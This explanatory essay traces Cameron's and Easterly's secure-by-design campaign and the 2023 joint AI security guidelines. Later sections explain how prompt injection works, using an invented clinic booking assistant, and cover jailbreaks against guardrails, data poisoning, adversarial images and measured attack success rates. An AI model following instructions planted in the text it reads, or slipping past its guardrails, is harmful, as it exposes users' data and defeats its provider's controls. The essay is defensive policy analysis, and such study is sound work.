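# Lindy Cameron, Jen Easterly and secure-by-design AI: making developers responsible for security

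## The argument that technology makers should carry the burden of security

Secure by design is an approach to computer security in which a product's maker treats protection against attack as a core requirement, from the product's conception through its whole life. The more common practice has been to sell software with flaws, find them afterwards and leave customers to install the fixes. In 2023 the heads of two government agencies, Lindy Cameron in the United Kingdom and Jen Easterly in the United States, argued that customers were doing too much of this work and makers too little. They first made this argument about ordinary software and extended it to artificial intelligence the same year.

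Cameron was chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, from October 2020 until 2024. She had previously worked in development and security policy. According to the government's announcement, *Lindy Cameron Appointed as New Permanent Under-Secretary, Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, she joined the Department for International Development in 1998, later ran its offices in Baghdad and Kabul, and led the reconstruction team in Helmand, Afghanistan. She became High Commissioner to India in April 2024, and in September 2026 the government named her head of the Foreign Office's civil service, the first woman in that post.

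Easterly, a US Army veteran, directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, from 2021 to January 2025. According to HSToday's *Former CISA Leader Jen Easterly Joins RSAC as CEO*, she has been chief executive of RSAC, which runs a large annual security conference in San Francisco, since January 2026. Her old post is still empty, and Geller (2026), in *Trump picks Palantir cybersecurity executive to lead CISA*, describes the November 2026 nomination as President Trump's second attempt to fill it.

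### Secure by design and secure by default

Cameron and Easterly usually paired "secure by design" with the narrower term "secure by default." A product is secure by default if it is safe to use as delivered, with the protective settings already on and at no extra cost.

If a firm buys an email service that is secure by default, multi-factor login comes switched on at the ordinary price, and an administrator who dislikes it has to turn it off. Multi-factor login asks each person for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password alone will not open an account. If the maker only offers it as an option, the administrator has to learn that it exists, find the setting and perhaps pay for a more expensive subscription.

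Good default settings do not make up for badly written code. Turning on two-step login by default does not help if a flaw in the code behind the login page lets an attacker bypass both steps. Earlier work on how the maker wrote and tested that code would have helped. Secure by design is the wider idea because it includes this work as well as the default settings.

### Easterly's speech at Carnegie Mellon

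Easterly (2023) gave the fullest early statement of the case in *Unsafe at Any CPU Speed*, a speech at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on 27 February 2023. The title echoes *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the American car industry. She began with the Chinese balloon that a US fighter had shot down that month. The whole country had watched the balloon, she observed, while Chinese intrusions into American computer networks went on every day and rarely made the news.

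She then turned from the intruders to the technology they break into. She described intrusions as a symptom and "unsafe technology products" as the cause. A break-in needs both an attacker and a flaw, so calling one of them the cause is partly a decision about where to act. That decision is defensible because many attackers work from countries that will not arrest them, whereas the flaws come from companies that a government can talk to, buy from or regulate.

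Easterly said nobody had acted already because people had stopped noticing the problem. She called this the "normalization of deviance", a phrase she borrowed from Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. It describes an organisation breaking its own safety rules so often that the breaches come to look normal. Easterly argued that software buyers now accept products with hundreds or thousands of defects, and accept that defence falls to consumers and small organisations, who know least about the threat and can do least about it.

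Easterly used the idea of an "accident boundary", the point of maximum risk beyond which an organisation has an accident. Companies try to stay away from it by training staff to spot fraudulent emails or by buying security tools. But if the design of the products they depend on keeps them at the boundary however much they spend, urging them to try harder will not work, and the remedy has to come from whoever controls the design.

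The better argument for holding technology makers responsible is that they introduced the flaws and can fix each one once for every customer. Greater wealth and skill are not enough reason, because banks are also richer and more skilled than a school district, and nobody proposes that banks should secure the school's software. An American official made a similar point in April 2023 at CYBERUK, the NCSC's annual conference. In the text the White House (2023) published, the speaker called the habit of pushing risk down to individuals, small businesses and local governments ineffective as well as unfair.

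Easterly's main example was the car. For the first half of the twentieth century, she said, people generally blamed crashes on bad drivers. Today buyers expect seatbelts, airbags and a body that crumples to absorb the impact, without paying extra. Yet when criminals break into a company's network, people blame the company for failing to install a patch and rarely ask why the product needed so many patches.

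The comparison with car safety is persuasive about who is to blame for insecure software, but it is a weaker guide to whether software will become safer as cars did. Attackers study software defences and look for ways round them, whereas the forces in a car crash do not adapt to seatbelts. Car makers also did not reform through goodwill alone. Easterly said that regulation had played a significant role in making cars safer, though she thought it no panacea, and she touched on legal liability and government purchasing as other levers.

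From this she drew three principles for makers:

1. The burden of safety should never fall solely on the customer, and makers must take ownership of their customers' security outcomes.
2. Makers should practise "radical transparency" about the safety problems of their products, and accept accountability for what they sell.
3. The leaders of these companies should make safe products an explicit aim and publish a plan for getting there.

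"Security outcomes" in the first principle means how secure customers are in practice, rather than which features a product offers. The maker of the email service may sell multi-factor login as an option, but if hardly any customers turn it on, the outcome is poor.

Easterly cited figures that companies had reported by early 2023 on the use of multi-factor login. Apple reported that 95% of iCloud users had it, while Twitter reported under 3%. At Microsoft, about a quarter of enterprise customers used it, and only about a third of their administrator accounts did, although attackers want those accounts most. Easterly attributed Apple's high rate to its decision to make multi-factor login the default, and she thanked Twitter and Microsoft for publishing figures that reflected poorly on them.

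The comparison is rough, because many iCloud users own several Apple devices and can easily supply a second proof of identity, and because a neglected Twitter account holds less worth protecting than a store of family photographs. Still, such differences would have to be enormous to explain a gap between 95% and 3%. The Microsoft figures are useful for a different reason, since those customers are organisations, many with staff employed to run the systems. The figures do not measure how many break-ins the default prevented.

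Easterly's main example of how software is built, as opposed to how its settings are configured, was the choice of programming language. In C and C++, a programmer's mistake can expose parts of a computer's memory that the program should never touch. Easterly attributed around two-thirds of known software vulnerabilities to such errors, most of which languages such as Rust and Go prevent. She cited Google's report that nobody had yet found a memory flaw in Android's Rust code. Researchers had had less time to search that code because it was new, but the result is what one would expect from Rust's design.

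An article in Foreign Affairs (2022) had already urged governments and large firms to take on some of the security burden that individuals were carrying. When Easterly and her colleague Eric Goldstein made their case in the same magazine in 2023, Google (2023) replied that it agreed, and asked for closer cooperation between companies, standards bodies and governments. In April 2023, three members of CISA's staff conceded that others had been pointing out the same problems for decades. They listed many reasons why little had changed, including customers' demand for new features and the need to keep old systems working, and they saw economic incentives at work in all of them. They also noted that software makers have no laws of physics or centuries of building codes to keep their products safe.

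Easterly has since put the point more bluntly, saying in an interview reported by the futures industry association FIA that the country has "a software quality problem" rather than a cybersecurity problem. She also suggested that AI's biggest contribution may be to update the old code that critical infrastructure runs on.

### The joint guide of April 2023

On 13 April 2023, six weeks after the speech, ten agencies from seven countries turned the three principles into advice in CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023). They were CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI from the United States, the NCSC from the United Kingdom, two cybersecurity authorities from New Zealand, and one each from Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands.

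The agencies asked makers to write a roadmap for changing how they develop software, with senior executives in charge of it. Memory-safe languages come first on the agencies' list of methods. Makers should also keep an inventory of the components in each product and give legal protection to researchers who report flaws. Products should not ship with a shared default password, and they should include activity logs, which investigators need after a break-in, at no extra charge. Multi-factor login should be on by default for administrators, who can opt out, and the product should keep prompting those who have not enrolled.

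The agencies proposed that makers replace "hardening guides" with "loosening guides". Many makers publish a hardening guide, a manual of the changes a customer must make before the product is safe. Plenty of customers never learn that it exists, and an attacker can read it as a list of weak points. The agencies wanted makers to ship the product in its safe state, with a loosening guide that explains which protections a customer may relax and what risk follows. Customers who do nothing would then be protected instead of exposed, and the work would fall to those who want less protection.

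The guide also sets out duties for buyers. Their IT departments should assess software before purchase and have the authority to object. If an organisation accepts a product's risk, a senior executive should approve the decision in writing and the board should receive regular updates on it. Users of cloud services should know which protections the supplier handles and which they are responsible for themselves.

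The agencies acknowledged that products that are secure by design "will continue to suffer vulnerabilities" and that the work may raise development costs. They expected maintenance and patching costs to fall in the long term, but gave no estimates for any of these costs.

Commenting on the guide in NCSC's *UK and international partners share advice to help turn the dial* (2023), Cameron hoped that the burden would be one that "is no longer carried largely by the consumer". Under the guide's first principle, the burden should not fall "solely" on the customer. Read literally, the principle is weaker than Cameron's version, because a maker could satisfy that part of it by taking on a small part of the work, while her version requires the larger share to move. Both versions leave the customer with something to do. Easterly's own statement, in CISA's *U.S. and International Partners Publish Secure-by-Design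 and -Default Principles and Approaches* (2023), even gave consumers the task of demanding that makers put safety first.

A week later Cameron opened CYBERUK in Belfast. The IoT Security Foundation's *The Digital Security by Design Programme and the Secure Networking by Design* quotes her as saying there that much of the digital world rests on "foundations that are flawed and vulnerable", which tomorrow's technology would inherit unless makers changed how they work. Computer Weekly's *CyberUK 23* (2023) reports that in the same speech she encouraged all businesses to consider Cyber Essentials, a certificate of basic security, as a yearly check. She said organisations with its controls in place were 80% less likely to claim on cyber insurance. However, firms that seek a certificate may well be more careful to begin with.

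Cameron took the same position that June. In *Lindy Cameron*, Dawood's interview for the New Statesman, she challenged industry to build security in from the start and also insisted that every organisation must protect itself. She also used cars as an example, but her point was that insurance helps to ensure that drivers have a licence and a decent safety record. In her speech on AI that month, *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House*, Cameron (2023) objected to users carrying the risk alone, but did not ask that they carry none of it.

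### The October 2023 revision

Hundreds of individuals, companies and associations commented on the April guide, most often asking for more detail. The agencies responded in October with a new edition of CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*. Wheeler (2023), who reviewed it in *Secure by Design* for an open-source security foundation, counted 36 pages, up from 14 in the first edition. Eight more bodies signed the new edition, from the Czech Republic, Israel, Japan, Norway, Singapore, South Korea and the Organization of American States.

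The agencies kept the three principles from April and mainly added a list of evidence that makers could publish to prove they had followed them. The list includes the share of customers who use multi-factor login, the share who run the latest version, and the name of the executive responsible. The agencies also said that makers should watch how customers use a product in the field and judge themselves by the results rather than by what they spend. After a break-in, a maker should explain whether a protection the customer had not switched on would have stopped the attack, rather than simply reply that it was off. If it would have, the maker should consider making it the default at no charge.

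Such published evidence also helps buyers compare products. The agencies hoped for a culture of "secure by demand", in which customers ask sellers hard questions before signing. In CISA's announcement, Easterly made this the point of the revision, saying that customers need to be able to demand more from their vendors. This is in some tension with her Carnegie Mellon speech. If consumers and small organisations understand the threat least, they are poorly placed to ask hard questions, and the pressure will have to come mostly from large buyers.

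The agencies admitted that smaller makers may struggle to follow many of the suggestions. Wheeler added that some of the suggestions suit open-source software badly, especially where users pay the developers nothing. SIIA, a trade association for software companies, supported the aims but preferred flexible principles to rigid controls. The guide was voluntary, but Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) reported that CISA's effort was widely seen as a step towards legal liability.

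The agencies also made clear that the new edition applies to the makers of AI systems and models. They acknowledged that some practices might need adjusting for AI, but wrote that the three principles hold for all AI systems. They also wrote that makers should be as open about the data and models that go into machine learning as about the components of any other software.

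## Cameron's case for building security into AI from the start

Cameron applied the argument to AI in a June 2023 speech at Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs. ChatGPT had been public for about half a year, and the excitement reminded her of the internet boom of the 1990s, when she was a management consultant and start-ups were appearing everywhere. People then assumed the internet would be benign and gave little thought to security.

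Cameron did not lay out her case as a formal argument, but it comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The people who spread the internet trusted others to use it responsibly, and attackers still exploit weaknesses that go back to its beginning.
2. When developers work fast they often treat security as secondary, and AI is developing fast.
3. Nobody can rely on adding security to AI afterwards.
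4. It is wrong to expect individual users to carry the risk alone.
5. So vendors must take more responsibility and build security in from the outset, and AI developers must predict possible attacks and find ways to mitigate them.

Even if later repairs are unreliable and individuals cannot cope alone, it does not quite follow that developers should be responsible for security. Security firms, insurers or the companies that buy AI could do the work instead. The earlier point that a maker can fix a flaw once for every customer largely answers this objection. Cameron also hinted at a fairness argument when she asked companies "profiting from AI" to be responsible vendors.

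Her argument depends mostly on the third premise, which she supported in the speech with little beyond the history of the internet. She gave another reason in July, in the BBC's *AI must have better security, says top cyber official*, saying that the "scale and complexity" of AI models would make it much harder to retrofit security if developers neglected the basic principles early on. Lorenzo Cavallaro, a computer scientist at University College London, described data poisoning, which fits her point. An attacker plants bad examples in the data from which a model learns, and investigators can identify the damage only in retrospect. Because poisoned data affects the whole model, the developer may have to retrain it rather than just replace a faulty line of code.

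The headline of Dawood's interview has Cameron saying that "You can't retrofit security into AI". In the speech, she made the milder claim that we cannot *rely* on our ability to do it. The milder claim is the one worth testing, because a single successful retrofit would refute the headline's version.

Easterly reached the same conclusion from the speed and power of AI. CIO Dive reported that in May 2023 she blamed the technology industry for putting speed to market ahead of security and warned against repeating the mistake. She was firmer in November, on the day that agencies from 18 countries endorsed joint guidelines on AI security. Ljunggren, in *AI threat demands new approach to security designs*, reports that she again complained that consumers have to patch flawed products and said, "We can't live in that world with AI." She was presumably objecting to the reliance on customers to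 keep up with patches rather than demanding flawless products, since she had said in May that the number of flaws was "not going to go to zero".

### What Cameron left to users

Cameron objected to users "solely" carrying the burden of risk and wanted vendors to take "more responsibility". Both phrases imply that users would still carry some of the burden. She called for a larger shift in her April statement.

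In the speech, Cameron named three priorities for the NCSC's work on AI. The first was that organisations using AI should understand the risks they run and how to mitigate them. The others were to use AI for defence and to learn how hostile states and criminals use it. Some of the risks to organisations come from their own conduct. Staff may paste confidential documents into a chatbot, for example, and even a vendor with flawless code cannot know which documents an employer meant to keep private. Cameron also wanted chief executives to make security central when they decide whether to invest in AI. She told Dawood that businesses should choose their suppliers carefully and map how much they depend on them.

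In her best-known line from the BBC interview, Cameron said, "I don't want consumers to have to worry". She wanted the producers to do the thinking. But in her speech she called it vital for people as well as organisations to understand the risks of the AI they use. The two statements are consistent if people can be free of worry and still have some responsibility, as a bank's customers need not worry about the vault but still have to keep their PINs secret.

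The idea of shared responsibility was not new. Cerf (2019), one of the internet's main designers, had told a conference that "we cannot escape some personal responsibility" for making it safer. More recently, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, including security flaws, over three rounds in late 2025. For nearly every risk, the median expert rated AI users and the affected public 4 or 5 out of 5 for vulnerability. For responsibility, the affected public mostly got 2 or 3, while developers of general-purpose AI got 4 or 5.

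These opinions come from people who work on AI risk. Only nine of them reported working for a leading AI company, so a panel of vendors might have answered differently. Like Cameron, the experts gave the public a small share of the responsibility and developers a large one. But they gave governments and regulators as much responsibility as developers, while Cameron, who ran a government agency, promised advice and called for no new law.

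### How far the internet comparison holds

The engineers who designed the internet attribute its weak security to practical tradeoffs more than to misplaced trust. David Clark, its chief protocol architect in the 1980s, told SC Magazine (2019) that they had thought about security a lot but lacked the tools, because encryption came in separate, expensive boxes. Steve Crocker, who worked on the ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, said they had traded security for speed. In the South China Morning Post's *The internet was born with two major flaws*, Cerf says that researchers had published a suitable method of encryption by 1977, but he had been working on the network for five years and did not want to stop and add it.

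This supports Cameron's second premise, about haste, better than her first. Crocker said that so few people used the early network that the engineers could easily trace anyone who abused it. Trust was reasonable under those conditions and became naive later, in the period Cameron was describing, when the public arrived.

The record on retrofitting is mixed. Cerf holds that security "is retrofittable into the internet", and two-factor login and the encryption that now protects most visits to websites support his view. He found security easier to add than a larger system of network addresses, which engineers began working on in the mid-1990s. More than two decades later, Google estimated that little more than a quarter of its users had one of the new addresses.

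Other security flaws were fixed late or never. Dan Lynch, who helped to develop the early protocols, told SC Magazine that from the beginning anyone could forge the sender of an email, and that email would never be secure. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) call the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between networks, inherently insecure and too entrenched to replace. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes SQL injection, a flaw that let attackers slip database commands into web forms. Better defaults have made it rare, but only after a decade of break-ins.

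The successes seem to differ from the failures in how many parties have to change together. A single website can turn on encryption once browsers support it, whereas a new routing protocol needs networks all over the world to adopt it.

By that measure, some AI should be easier to repair than the internet was. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it for every customer at once, without customers installing anything. But this does not help if the company has no fix, which may happen when the fault lies in what the model learned. It does not help with open models either, since anyone can download and keep a copy, and Sinha and colleagues point out that developers cannot mitigate flaws in such a model after releasing it. They add that AI, unlike internet routing, is not yet locked into insecure foundations. So Cameron's third premise still stands as worded in her speech,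 though the example of the internet supports it less than she suggested.

She also did not mention that early security may slow adoption. Even with hindsight, Cerf doubts that building encryption into the internet at launch would have been a good idea. He told the South China Morning Post that most early users were students, many of whom might have lost their keys and locked themselves out, and that the network might never have caught on. Crocker also thinks that more attention to security would have slowed the internet's growth in the 1990s. Building security into AI early may likewise delay useful products. Cameron argued that security builds trust and so helps society gain the benefits. That may be true for a hospital choosing a diagnostic system, but the early internet grew very quickly with hardly any security.

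### Is AI ordinary software?

Two CISA officials, Lai and Spring, reached Cameron's conclusion without relying on history. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, they argued in August 2023 that AI is "a type of software system", so its makers have the same responsibilities to customers as other software makers. They complained that AI engineers had skipped ordinary precautions. For example, they said programs that open model files should guard against code hidden in them, and flaws in AI systems should get numbers in the public catalogue that the rest of the industry uses.

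Lai and Spring admitted that some problems would remain after all this, such as adversarial machine learning, in which attackers exploit weaknesses particular to systems that learn from data. For example, an attacker might alter an image so that a model misreads it. But they argued that such problems matter mainly when the system is otherwise secure. Attackers already know how to break into the computer a model runs on and change its output from there, so a company wastes its effort if it hardens the model but leaves the server exposed.

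This is sound advice about where to start, but whether it holds as a general ranking depends on which attack is easier. The BBC describes a test in which researchers put stickers on a stop sign and an AI system mistook it for a speed limit sign. An attacker needs no access to the car's computers to do this, and fixing every ordinary flaw in them would not prevent it. The same is true of prompt injection, in which text causes a language model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its provider or user. David C, writing for Cameron's former agency in December 2025, called it dangerous to treat prompt injection as a familiar software flaw, because developers may never fully fix it.

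In the speech, Cameron called adversarial attacks "an entirely new category of attack" and did not say that AI was ordinary software. She also said that even the creators of large language models do not fully know what happens inside them, which she named as one of the main challenges for safety and security. If that is right, it is a problem for both her own conclusion and CISA's slogan, because developers would have to predict attacks on something they do not fully understand.

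In *AI Red Teaming*, written for CISA in November 2024, Spring and Bawa answered a version of this objection by arguing that all software is partly unpredictable. In 1986 a flaw in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. Its program sometimes carried out operations in the wrong order, a kind of error that is hard to reproduce or trace to particular lines of code. In 2021 changing a few bytes in the data sent to NGINX, a popular web server, could give an attacker control of the whole machine. They also cited Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property.

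The examples show that software was unpredictable before AI, but AI may still be more unpredictable. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but engineers can still prove things about a particular program whose code they can read. The Therac-25 error, however long it took to find, was in the code and could be corrected. When a cleverly worded request gets past a language model's safeguards, there may be no faulty line of code to correct. Spring and Bawa concluded more narrowly that the established framework for testing software can cover AI with some adaptation.

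Sinha and colleagues accept this point but insist that AI differs from ordinary software. They want the specialists who stage mock attacks on AI to work with those who do so on ordinary systems, since real attackers exploit whatever is weakest. Programmers write ordinary code for people to read, and its common flaws come from isolated mistakes, often with small fixes. Models, however, fail in ways that nobody predicted and that are hard to explain afterwards. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have studied doctored images for over a decade, with little progress on making models resist them.

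AI companies are divided too. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws from outside researchers. They found that 36% had no channel for such reports, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Most vendors thus either treat AI flaws as ordinary ones or have not considered the matter, and it is unclear from their policies which is true. OpenAI, by contrast, told researchers that security issues in its models were not standalone flaws that it could fix directly. Piao and colleagues worry that the industry will repeat the software habit of shipping first and fixing flaws in later versions.

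For Cameron's purposes, I-told-you-so comparisons with old software matter less than what a developer can do about a model that nobody fully understands.

 

A developer can foresee kinds of attack without being able to explain the model, and can limit the damage by restricting what the model may read or do. Sinha and colleagues argue more generally that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts if they put the right controls around them. Read this way, Cameron's demand is reasonable. The opacity of models strengthens the case for making it early, though it also means that some risk will remain after the developer has done everything possible.

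### Hype and practical steps

Cameron closed the speech by warning that people could miss the practical steps needed to secure AI amid the "huge dystopian hype" about it. She did not say which predictions she had in mind, or that they were false. Many specialists take very bad outcomes seriously. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Someone who shares those fears can still support the practical steps Cameron wanted. The disagreement is over whether talk of catastrophe draws attention to that work or away from it.

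Cameron has said little in public about AI security since 2023, and the main reason is probably her move to diplomacy in 2024. At the launch of the joint guidelines in November 2023, she said international action was needed to keep up with AI and to stop security from becoming a postscript, according to Professional Security. *UK showcase demonstrates AI leadership and partnership with India* (2026), published by the UK government, describes a reception in Delhi in February 2026 where she called herself "a tech optimist at heart". She supported international cooperation and responsible development there but did not return to the duties of vendors.

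## How the 2023 guidelines divide duties between AI providers and users

The NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published on 27 November 2023, set out who should do what about AI security. The NCSC led the work with CISA, and 21 partner agencies and ministries joined them. Together they represent 18 countries, including all of the G7 but not China or Russia.

The guidelines are voluntary, and a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2023) described them as non-binding and mostly general. According to The Record's *AI systems ‘subject to new types of vulnerabilities’* (2023), the British minister for AI said at the launch that the government had no immediate plan to legislate and was working on a voluntary code of practice. The agencies thanked seventeen other organisations by name for contributing, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. However, the signatories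 listed in NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* are all government bodies, so the companies that helped write the advice did not promise to follow it.

Cameron said at the launch that security should be "a core requirement throughout" development. Easterly told Reuters that AI "should not just be about cool features" or the race to market, and that the countries had agreed that security was the most important task of the design phase. But the guidelines list security alongside functionality, user experience, performance and legal requirements as factors for designers to weigh, without ranking them.

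### The rule for allocating responsibility

The agencies define a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A user gives the system inputs and receives its outputs. The agencies admitted that this division fits fewer and fewer products, because companies now build on other companies' models, data and services. They therefore also count a company that builds another provider's model into its own product as a user, although it is also a provider to its own customers.

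The guidelines place responsibility on providers because users usually lack the "visibility and/or expertise" to understand and deal with the risks. The lack of visibility is the stronger reason, because a large bank can hire experts, but if it rents a model over the internet, those experts still cannot inspect the data used to train it.

The agencies concluded that providers of AI components should take responsibility for the security outcomes of everyone who later relies on those components, including people who have never dealt with the provider directly. Providers should build in protections where possible and make the most secure option the default for any setting. For the risks that remain, providers should tell users which ones they and their own users are accepting, and advise them on how to use the component securely.

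In *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine read the guidelines as giving developers "primary responsibility". That matches Cameron's wish for the larger share of the burden to move to developers.

The weak point of the rule is the phrase "where possible". The agencies did not say whether it covers a protection that is technically possible but would slow the product down or remove a feature that customers like. In practice the provider decides. The provider also decides much of what users must do, because the agencies addressed hardly any duties to users directly and instead asked providers to state clearly which aspects of security users are responsible for. A provider acting in bad faith could declare a risk unavoidable, mention it on a help page and say that it had followed the rule. A warning that nobody reads does not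 make customers safer, so the best answer to such a provider is the commitment to security outcomes.

A company that trains a general-purpose model, in turn, cannot know whether a customer will connect it to a recipe collection or a payroll system. This may be why the agencies aimed the guidelines mainly at the companies between model developers and end users. In the NCSC's launch blog post, *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W described the main audience as providers who use hosted models or connect to another company's model through its API.

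### Duties at each stage

The agencies sorted the provider's duties into design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance.

At the design stage, a provider should first be confident that the task needs AI. It should then model the threats by working out what would happen to the system, its users and wider society if an attacker took over an AI component or the component behaved unexpectedly. If the AI can trigger actions, such as changing files, the provider should restrict which actions it can take. Riskier capabilities should stay off until the provider has explained them and the user has opted in, so that using them is the user's choice.

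Most of the work at the development stage concerns suppliers and records. Providers should hold the suppliers of models and data to the standards they apply to other software, and be ready to switch to an alternative for their most important systems. They should also document where the training data came from, what the system is for and how it might fail. These records matter because a company in the middle of the supply chain can only warn its customers about weaknesses that its supplier has documented.

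Before deployment, the provider should test the system's security, for example by having specialists stage mock attacks, and should tell users about the system's known limitations. The agencies treated security incidents as inevitable and asked providers to plan for them. They also asked providers to give customers good audit logs at no extra charge, as the April 2023 guide had done for ordinary software. They went a little beyond secure defaults by saying that the most secure setting should ideally be the only one.

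Once the system is in operation, the provider should monitor its inputs and behaviour and deliver updates automatically by default. Automatic updates are harder to get right for AI than for ordinary software, because a change to the model, data or instructions can alter how the whole system behaves. After an update, a customer may be running a rather different system from the one it tested. The agencies asked providers to treat major updates as new versions and to let users try them in advance.

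As in the April guide, the agencies conceded that this work is expensive but expected it to save money later. In these guidelines, they expected the savings to come from avoiding redesigns.

### An invented example: the clinic's booking assistant

Suppose a small software firm sells clinics an assistant that answers patients' messages and books their appointments. The firm rents a language model that a large AI company runs on its own servers, then adds instructions and a connection to the clinic's calendar. This kind of arrangement is common.

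| Party | Role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Provider of the model | Gives the firm a tested model with safe default settings, notice of major changes, and warnings about weaknesses it cannot remove |
| Software firm | User of the model and provider of the assistant | Checks the AI company's security before choosing it; gives the clinic an assistant with limited powers, free logs, automatic updates and a clear list of what the clinic must handle |
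| Clinic | User of the assistant | Handles the tasks on that list, such as deciding which staff can change the settings |
| Patients | Users of the assistant | None in particular |

The firm is a user when it sends text to the model and a provider when it sells the assistant under its own name. If the assistant leaks appointments, the firm cannot put all the blame on the AI company, because the firm chose the model and decided what to connect it to. The AI company is also responsible, even if it has never heard of the clinic, because its duties extend down the supply chain.

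The firm would start its threat modelling by considering what could go wrong at a clinic. The assistant might show one patient another's appointment, or cancel a whole morning's bookings. Because the calendar holds confidential information, the agencies would expect the firm to treat these risks as critical. The firm might let the assistant cancel one booking at a time and require a receptionist to approve bulk cancellations.

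An organisation's duties depend largely on whose name is on the product. If the clinic had commissioned the assistant and put it into service under its own name, the clinic would meet the definition of a provider and take on a provider's duties, even if it employed no programmers.

### Prompt injection as the hard case

The rule is easy to apply when the provider can remove the flaw. Prompt injection is harder because the provider may be unable to.

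A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from a single stretch of text called the prompt. In a product like the booking assistant, the prompt contains both the developer's instructions and outside material, such as a patient's message. David C explains that the model draws no inherent distinction between instructions to follow and data to read. If an outsider puts instructions in the message, the model may follow them.

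People often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older flaw that developers can properly fix by sending the command and the data to a database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Nobody has an equivalent fix for language models. Developers can train a model to give priority to their instructions, mark off outside material or try to detect attacks, but in David C's view these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. Blocking known attack phrases is weaker still, because an attacker can reword the attack endlessly.

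He concluded in December 2025 that developers may never fully remove the flaw, so organisations should manage it as a residual risk. If a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. In August 2023, three months before the guidelines, the NCSC had reported research suggesting that a model inherently cannot tell an instruction from the data that comes with it. The agencies already had reason to think that providers could not remove one important flaw when they wrote the rule on residual risk.

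In June 2026, NIST, the American standards agency, announced a mathematical result that supports the same conclusion. NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev had studied guardrails, meaning the policies, filters and monitoring that keep an AI system within its provider's rules. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) represented them as a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. He then adapted Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

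The proof concerns statements of the form "no program of *n* bits or fewer prints this forbidden prompt." Many such statements are true, because there are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs that short. Suppose the checker could verify one for any *n*. Someone could then write a program that searches through pairs of forbidden prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepts a pair, then prints that prompt. The program has a fixed length apart from the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to store, so for large *n* it is shorter than *n* bits. But it prints a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot verify some true statements about forbidden prompts.

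Vassilev concluded that some hostile prompt will get past any finite set of guardrails. This last step is less rigorous than the theorem. The truths the checker misses are about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing anything about that. A system that refused every request would also let no attack through, though it would be useless. Vassilev also gives simpler reasons that still make the conclusion plausible in practice. There are countless ways to hide a harmful request in ordinary language, and today's models accept such long prompts that nobody could test them all.

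His work is also mainly about jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden content out of a system. In prompt injection, the attacker is often a third party and the user is the victim. David C's account of how models process text is better evidence on prompt injection.

Neither of them thought defence was futile. Vassilev's proof does not show attackers how to find the prompts that work, and he recommended that organisations keep searching for such prompts themselves, update their guardrails against each one and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford. A provider therefore has to pay for security testing permanently, not only before release.

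The effort has made the risk much smaller. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, working as a browser agent, failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. But an attacker can send the same email to a million people for almost nothing, so even a low success rate can produce many victims. Anthropic wrote of an earlier model that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk". Providers still have to tell users about the risk that remains.

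### Containment, disclosure and what returns to the user

If the provider cannot remove the flaw, its main task is to limit what a successful attack can do. David C recommends doing this with ordinary code, which works the same way whatever the model has read. He also repeats a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

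In the clinic, the software would let the assistant reach only the list of free slots and the appointments of the patient whose message it is handling. Hidden instructions in the message could then disrupt the sender's own booking but not expose anyone else's. The AI company cannot set this limit because it does not control the clinic's calendar, so the job falls to the software firm, even though that firm cannot repair the model. Prompt injection thus moves much of the practical work from the company that made the model to the company that built the product. The limit also makes the assistant slightly less convenient for patients, since it can no longer arrange a swap between two of them.

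The other task is disclosure. OpenAI, for example, conceded in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. It advised people who use the agent in its Atlas browser to stay logged out of websites where they can, check the agent's requests for confirmation carefully and give it narrow tasks.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes two measures the company added in February 2026. Lockdown Mode cuts off live web access and several other features that an attacker could use to extract private data. It is optional, and OpenAI says most users do not need it. The "Elevated Risk" label marks features with risks the industry cannot yet fully prevent, most often prompt injection.

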